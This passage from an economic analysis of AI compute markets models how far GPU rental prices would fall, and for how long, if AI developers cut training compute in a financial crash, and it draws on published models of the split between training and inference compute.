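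Suppliers would have good reasons to renegotiate before a default. Alphabet owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so a default would hurt them as shareholders too. OpenAI's suppliers are in a similar position. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and earned $10 billion from it in the September quarter, or 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German market report. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion.

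A supplier in this position might cut the agreed rent by 30 percent, or let the developer pay later, to avoid having to find new users for hundreds of thousands of chips during a slump. Either way, the developer would keep its compute. This would weaken hopes that a crash would slow AI development, much as an overhang would, although no chips would change hands.

### Chips already bought and chips on order

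Owners keep their chips running because they have already paid most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Dylan Patel put the price of compute at $10 to $15 million per megawatt per year, so the data centre would bring in $10 to $15 billion a year. That price would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the owner would save money by switching the data centre off.

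Bankruptcy wouldn't change that. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September. If it failed, its creditors would take over the data centres or sell them, and the new owners would face the same running costs. A buyer who paid half the chips' original price could make a profit at rents that had bankrupted CoreWeave.

Chips that nobody has bought yet are different, because the buyer still has to raise the money. If a cloud company borrows the whole $38 billion and repays it in equal instalments over five years, it pays about $9.5 billion a year at 8 percent interest and $12.2 billion at 18 percent. With running costs, it needs $10.4 billion of rent a year at the lower rate and $13.1 billion at the higher one. The example is crude, since buildings last longer than five years and a lender with a claim on the chips would charge less than the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. But it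 shows how a funding squeeze can stop new projects without taking working chips out of service.

Cancelled orders would make the freed compute much easier to absorb. If the world's stock of compute tripled in the year after a cut, uses other than the five developers' research would have to grow 3.6- to 3.9-fold. They would have to grow 2.4- to 2.5-fold if the stock doubled, 1.7- to 1.8-fold if it grew by half, and 12 to 17 percent if no new chips were added. A severe crash might therefore leave a large surplus for a year and then a shortage, because too few companies had ordered chips while prices were low.

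Much depends on how fast companies can cut their orders. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), citing the rating agency Moody's, reports that customers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. By mid-2026 the five largest US cloud companies had also made about $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly excluded from their adjusted debt, including about $1 trillion in leases on data centres they hadn't begun to use. New chips would probably keep arriving for many months after customers and investors pulled back.

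By early December there was little sign of a general cut. Moody's thought these five companies and CoreWeave could spend more than $1 trillion on capital investment in 2027, up from more than $800 billion in 2026, and it didn't forecast a fall in demand. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce, which counts nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, forecast $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027. Part of that increase pays for more expensive components, so the number of chips will grow more slowly than spending.

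Investors expected some retreat. In Bank of America's November survey, which PYMNTS cites, 52 percent of fund managers thought that at least one of the largest cloud companies would announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The companies do depend on outside money, but less than the headlines suggest. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. To live within their combined cash flow, they would have to spend 14 percent less. (The real cut would be somewhat deeper, because only Microsoft covered its own spending and it wouldn't hand its surplus to the others.)

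Smaller cloud companies would have to cut much further. Anthropic warned investors that its partners might not be able to raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If Lambda or Nscale delivered late for that reason, Anthropic could leave seemingly binding contracts. Other buyers may also be getting stricter. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

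In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. This held for Anthropic in the autumn, when it raised its $92 billion in the middle of the sell-off, but it is doubtful for companies that depend on the bond market.

Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, observed in November that analysts were trimming their forecasts for the build-out while companies renting out chips said that customers were lined up for years. But some of the largest of these customers are AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the queue is poor evidence of what would happen if those developers broke their commitments.

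### Whether a company short of cash would protect serving

Inference need not collapse along with training. Serving makes money and research doesn't, so a company short of cash should cut serving last, and a squeeze on funding should move compute towards customers. Anthropic's first-half revenue could have fallen by 85 percent and still covered the compute used for paying customers, or by about two-thirds if partner fees and marketing costs had stayed the same.

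The reply is convincing about a developer's existing customers, but it doesn't follow that the developer can find enough new ones. Even in the mildest row of the stress test, Anthropic needs to serve twice as much inference. Lower prices would help fill the chips, but they would reduce total revenue if the whole market's price elasticity is below one, as the short-run evidence suggests. A developer that needs cash might prefer to keep its prices up and leave some chips to its researchers.

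Competition could force prices down anyway. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 1.1 between providers, which means that a single seller that cuts its price by 10 percent raises its revenue by about 1 percent. That gain is a weak incentive to cut prices, but the incentive would be stronger for a company with idle chips it has already paid for. Developers can also limit their losses by discounting only batch jobs, night-time use or their cheaper models.

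Research may also be better protected than the reply assumes. After the weak launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $12 billion below its internal outlook, so a board could reasonably conclude that its serving income depends on the next model. In a mild squeeze, a developer would probably cut its more speculative experiments, free access and short-term rentals, and only the cancelled rentals would put chips on the open market.

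## A model of compute prices after a training cut

The model below gives a rough estimate of how far rents would fall if freed chips reached the market. It uses four numbers: the share of compute that already does inference (s), the fraction of research compute that developers cut (c), the price elasticity of demand for inference (e), and the level of that demand after the shock (d, where 1 means unchanged). It is only an illustration, because it has one kind of chip, one rent and no contracts.

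### How the model works

Call the total amount of compute 1. Inference uses s of it and research uses 1 − s, so the cut frees c(1 − s). If inference takes all the freed chips, it grows from s to s + c(1 − s). Dividing by s gives the factor by which it has to grow:

m = 1 + c(1 − s)/s

Suppose the rent changes to p times its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers then want d × p^(−e) times as much inference as before. The rent settles where this equals m:

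p = (m/d)^(−1/e)

For example, if half of all compute is used for inference and developers halve their research compute, inference has to grow 1.5-fold to absorb the freed compute. With an elasticity of 1 and unchanged demand, the rent falls by 33 percent, to 1/1.5 of its old level.

The right value of s depends on who can use the freed chips. If anyone can, 75 percent fits. Halving research then frees an eighth of all compute, which is about the share of the world's stock that the five leading developers would have freed at the end of 2025. If only the developers' own customers can use the chips, lower values apply. One is 50 percent, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2025, and another is 27 percent, the most that paying customers used at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

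The table assumes that developers halve their research compute.

| Inference share and demand | Growth needed (m/d) | Fall in rent, e = 0.5 | Fall in rent, e = 1 | Fall in rent, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, demand unchanged | 1.17 times | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| 50%, demand unchanged | 1.5 times | 56% | 33% | 18% |
| 27%, demand unchanged | 2.35 times | 82% | 57% | 35% |
| 50%, demand halved | 3 times | 89% | 67% | 42% |

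The elasticity matters about as much as the inference share. The short-run evidence suggests a value below one, so prices would probably fall more in the first months than in the e = 1 case. The higher elasticities are more plausible after a year or two.

The rent for an H100 can't fall by 89 percent, the largest fall in the table. EconoTimes put it at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and an 89 percent fall would bring it to 30 cents. Power and upkeep cost around 40 cents an hour, so owners would switch some H100s off and the rent would stop falling at about 40 cents.

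Unmet demand from customers whom providers had turned away would also limit the fall in rent, because it puts d above 1. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* describes such rationing in China, where a leading AI app had not opened new subscriptions and made free users wait a week after they reached their limit. The rent stays the same only if d is as large as m. That requires unmet demand equal to 17 percent of current inference if the inference share is 75 percent, 50 percent if the split is even, and 135 percent if the share is 27 percent. If unmet demand were only 10 percent, the fall for an even split would shrink from 33 to 27 percent. Users who want more free access don't raise d, because they wouldn't pay the old rent.

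### How long rents would stay low

The rent regains its old level once demand has outgrown supply by the factor m/d. The time this takes, in years, is

t = ln(m/d) / ln(demand growth / supply growth)

where both growth figures are yearly factors. Elasticity doesn't appear in this formula, because it determines how far the rent falls and not how much customers want at the old rent.

| Inference share and demand | Demand grows 10-fold a year, supply 3.4-fold | Demand 10-fold, supply 4.6-fold | Demand 5-fold, supply 3.4-fold |
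|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, demand unchanged | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 50%, demand unchanged | 4.5 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 27%, demand unchanged | 9.5 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 50%, demand halved | 12 months | 17 months | 34 months |

The tenfold figure for tokens and the 3.4-fold figure for the capacity to serve them are Epoch AI's estimates from May, and 4.6 is its later figure for agents. The fivefold figure is an assumption that allows for compute per token falling as customers move to smaller models. If demand grows no faster than supply, the rent never recovers. That could easily happen after customers cut back, so even the 34 months in the last row may be optimistic.

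Past rents provide a check on these growth rates. If the elasticity is 1, tenfold growth in demand and 3.4-fold growth in supply should nearly triple the rent every year, even without a cut. According to iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which uses Silicon Data's index, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. At that pace the rent would double in a year. The 35 percent rise that Asianet Newsable reported for January to late October is equivalent to about 45 percent a year, and at that pace the rent would recover from a one-third fall in 13 months. So the fivefold assumption fits the H100 better than the tenfold one. The B200's 120 percent rise, equivalent to about 2.6-fold a year, is much closer to the tenfold assumption, but on Silicon Data's figures the B200's rent rose by less than a fifth.

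Recovery could take longer than any of these rents suggest, because demand for research helped push them up. The formula also assumes that research compute, once halved, starts growing again as fast as the total stock. If it stayed flat, inference would also have to absorb the new chips that would have gone to research. With inference demand growing tenfold a year and the total stock 3.4-fold, recovery would then take about 6 months instead of 4.5 if research and inference started with equal shares, and 13.5 months instead of 9.5 if inference started with 27 percent.

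Even after the rent returns to its old level, it may be well below what it would have been without the cut. In the even-split example, it stays a third lower for as long as research keeps its reduced share. The training overhang ends when the rent reaches its old level, because developers can then buy no more compute than they could before the cut. But anyone estimating how much the cut slows the remaining developers should compare them with a world without the cut, where rents would have kept rising.

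### What a lower rent does to the cost of training

A training run of 5×10^26 operations illustrates the size of these changes in dollars. Epoch AI converts operations to dollars by dividing them by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 9.89×10^14 16-bit operations per second. At 35 percent utilisation, meaning 35 percent of that peak, it performs 1.25×10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 400 million chip-hours. The run costs $800 million at $2 per chip-hour and $400 million at $1.

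Utilisation matters as much as rent. At 15 percent utilisation, the low end of Epoch AI's range for pre-training, the same run needs about 940 million chip-hours, so the developer would save nothing if it had to accept that level to get a rent of $1.

At the October rent of $2.74, the run costs $1.1 billion. With unchanged demand and an elasticity of 1, it would cost about $940 million after the cut if the inference share is 75 percent, $730 million if it is 50 percent, and $470 million if it is 27 percent. In these three cases, a developer with a fixed budget could buy 1.17, 1.5 or 2.35 times as much compute as before.

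Most of the saving would come from experiments. If the final training run takes a tenth of research spending, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a lab with an $800 million final run spends $8 billion on research, including that run. Halving the rental price of compute would save it $4 billion, only $400 million of it on the final run.

Low rents also have to last long enough to be useful. On 100,000 H100s, the run takes 167 days, or about 5.5 months, but the rent recovers in 4.5 months under an even split with tenfold growth in demand. A developer that paid the going rent throughout would pay an average of 14 percent less than the old rent, instead of 33 percent less. It could try to lock in the low rent with a long contract, but an owner who also expected a quick recovery wouldn't offer one.

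### Whether absorbed compute can still leave an overhang

Absorption requires chips to stay busy and rent for close to their old price, so it rules out a general glut of cheap chips. Particular kinds of compute could still be cheap, though, and absorption doesn't show that training has slowed.

The model gives all the freed chips to inference, although developers who are still training would bid for them too. This is realistic if a government limits how much compute developers may train on. But investors cut budgets and not chips, so suppose instead that research has half its old budget in dollars and spends all of it at any rent. With an elasticity of 1, inference customers also spend a fixed sum, and the new rent is simply the remaining spending divided by the amount of compute:

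p = ds + (1 − c)(1 − s)

With an even split and unchanged demand, the rent falls by 25 percent instead of 33. Two-thirds of the freed chips go to inference and the rest return to research, so research compute falls by a third even though its budget fell by half. If the inference share is 27 percent, the rent falls by a little over a third and research compute falls by about a fifth.

If inference demand also halves, then with an even split the rent falls by half and inference ends up with as many chips as it had before. Research regains all the chips it gave up, so investors would have halved the research budget without reducing research compute.

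When the remaining developers bid for the freed chips, they therefore make the rent look steadier while moving the chips back into training. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that something similar may be happening with chips freed by new US curbs on Chinese companies, and that those chips could go to Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term.

**Large clusters.** The rent for a single chip is a poor guide to the rent for a complete training cluster. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim in late November that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk sells both, and SpaceX had just lowered its prices. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), which relays a SemiAnalysis note, SpaceX cut its asking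 rent for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. New Street Research, which CafeF also cites, thought SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, and didn't see the cut as a price collapse. The lower rent was still well above the $7.19 quoted elsewhere for a B300 that month.

If Musk is right, a training cut could make large clusters much cheaper without changing the rent of single chips. Suppose a chip in a large cluster rents for $8 an hour because developers need it for training, while the same chip rents for $6 on its own. If most of those developers leave, the owner has to rent the cluster out for inference at $6 per chip. Inference has then absorbed the chips at its normal rent, but a developer still training pays a quarter less than before.

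The opposite could happen once owners have divided the clusters among many inference customers. Chips might then be cheap but too scattered for a large run. On 5,000 H100s, the run of 5×10^26 operations would take over nine years. Some evidence suggests that trainers care about more than rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a Chinese company seeking a connected cluster of 128 H200s for training. The company specified the networking, power supplies and support in detail but named no price. This is only one buyer, though, and Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* finds that inference customers also pay extra for immediately available chips.

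**Night-time capacity.** Chips that serve customers by day could still provide cheap compute at night. If a fleet of a million H100s is sized for the busiest hour and average use is 60 percent of that peak, it has 3.5 billion idle chip-hours a year, almost nine times what the example run needs. The owner gains from selling these hours at any price above the cost of power and wear, though competition from batch jobs would limit the discount. The idle hours suit rollouts and small experiments better than pre-training.

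An average rental price would hide low night-time prices. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy launched daily price assessments that separate on-demand chips from interruptible (spot) ones. If the gap between the two prices widened after a training cut, cheap night-time capacity would be a likely reason. The assessments cover publicly offered cloud services, so they would not show a developer's use of its own serving chips for research at night.

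Training can also become cheaper while rents hold steady, because new chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a run that costs $800 million today would cost about $615 million next year and $475 million the year after. A one-third fall in rent lowers the cost by as much as about a year and a half of this progress. In 2026 rents rose faster than chips improved, so not all renters benefited.

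Flat spending would also keep adding compute. If the world's stock tripled to 100 units over the past year, that year's purchases added about 67. If chips deliver 30 percent more compute per dollar each year, the same spending would add 87 units next year and 113 the year after, so the stock would triple again in two years, ignoring retired chips. A freeze on spending would slow growth considerably, but the remaining developers could still buy more compute each year.

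### A crash in which developers keep their chips

One view on LessWrong in 2025 was that a crash would mainly stop developers from building the next, larger training systems. OpenAI might stop growing at around $25 billion in yearly revenue, for example, but it would keep that revenue and its existing systems. The systems built in 2025 and 2026 would cost $22 to $35 billion and could train models using about 4×10^27 operations. Developers would scale down the next ones, due in 2027 and 2028, which might otherwise have cost $150 billion.

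In the model, c is then zero and only the growth of supply falls. No chips are freed, so the rent doesn't drop. It might rise, because customers would compete for fewer new chips. Training would slow without creating an overhang, and whether inference could absorb freed compute would hardly matter.

This seems to describe a mild crash better than a sudden release of chips would, because developers have signed long contracts for much of the compute they already use. It also shows that an overhang could replace little of the cancelled compute. If rents halve, a developer gets twice as much compute for its money, but the cancelled systems would have cost four to seven times as much as the existing ones and used better chips. With H100s at $1 an hour, a developer that can spend $800 million gets 10^27 operations, a quarter of what the 2025 and 2026 systems could do. Lower prices would help smaller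 developers catch up, but they wouldn't make the next step in scale affordable.

A harder crash could combine both effects. Suppose developers halve their research, chip spending stays flat, and demand for inference grows fivefold. Supply then grows by 87 percent in the first year instead of 3.4-fold, and with an even split the rent recovers in about 5 months instead of 13. The loss of investment that frees the chips would also shorten the period of low rents.

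Late in 2026, the larger systems were still going ahead. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that SpaceX's spending on computing capacity is expected to reach $390 billion in 2027. OpenAI's revenue had also grown to about twice the level at which it would stall under the LessWrong view.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is that customers respond directly to chip rents, although they pay for tokens. At Anthropic's margins, even if chips were free and the seller passed on the savings, use would rise by only 17 percent with an elasticity of 1. That would absorb the freed compute if the inference share is 75 percent, but not in the other cases. The model doesn't show whether competition would force such a seller to accept a lower margin.

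Using a single rental price for all chips also hides differences between chip generations, and it leaves out the spare compute that a developer holds when it keeps idle chips under a take-or-pay contract.

Choosing d is harder than it looks in the model, because a training cut can change the demand for inference. If AI models stop improving, some customers may leave. But developers can make up for less training by using more compute for each answer, such as by having a model try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Most published models of the split between training and inference are about this trade-off.

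### Published models of the split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* analyzes how a developer can reach a given output quality with the least total compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can keep the quality the same by using ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference compute. It then needs 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

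In general, suppose β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, T, can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, I. A small shift from inference to training then adds training compute proportional to βT and removes inference compute proportional to αI. These amounts are equal at the split that minimizes total compute, because otherwise a further shift one way or the other would reduce the total. Inference's share of compute is therefore β/(α + β), or one half if α and β are equal.

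Epoch AI expects developers to spend comparable amounts of compute on training and inference, because the trade-offs measured in its earlier study, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, are close to one for one. For repeated attempts that a computer can check with little compute, up to three orders of magnitude of training compute can replace six of inference, which would put inference's share of compute at a third. Training a smaller model on more data trades at most 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 of inference, which gives a share of 63 percent. These are maximum ranges, so the rate at any one developer's current split may differ. Still, most of the inference shares in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are between a quarter and a half, not far from the range of a third to 63 percent.

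The comparison is loose because the accounts count all research, including failed experiments, while Epoch AI's model covers only the training of a model that developers go on to use. Epoch AI's model also assumes that the developer knows future demand, and it contains no prices. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between countries, has no rental price for compute either and takes the training share as given. It puts the recent share at nearly 70 percent of AI data-centre capacity. With that share, halving research compute in the price model would lower the price by 54 percent, if demand has an elasticity of 1 and does not otherwise change.

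Epoch AI's trade-off between training and inference compute could reverse the price model's result. Suppose developers halve the training compute for their next models but customers insist on the quality they would otherwise have had. If training and inference compute trade one for one, each answer takes twice as much inference compute, so d rises to 2. With an even split and an elasticity of 1, the rent rises by a third instead of falling by a third. But the rise would come only when the next models were due, since existing models need no more compute. Many customers might also prefer a weaker answer to a bill twice as large.

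Less training can also make additional inference less useful. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) analyses a simple model in which the chance that all k attempts at a problem fail shrinks roughly as k^(−b). Halving that chance takes twice as many attempts if b is 1 and four times as many if b is 0.5. More training raises b until it reaches a limit set by how hard the problems are. Levi's rule is to invest in training until b is near that limit, and then in more attempts.

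If today's models are still well below the limit, a training cut would weaken the case for buying more attempts, and d would be lower than Epoch AI's trade-off suggests. Levi's model is linear, assumes a perfect checker, and was tested on simulations, image labels and school mathematics, so it can't show how close commercial models are to the limit. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such research, finds support for fitting the split to each task and workload, but no split that is best everywhere. The effect on d may therefore differ between customers. A programmer whose tests catch every wrong attempt can replace training with inference much more easily than a lawyer who has to read each draft.
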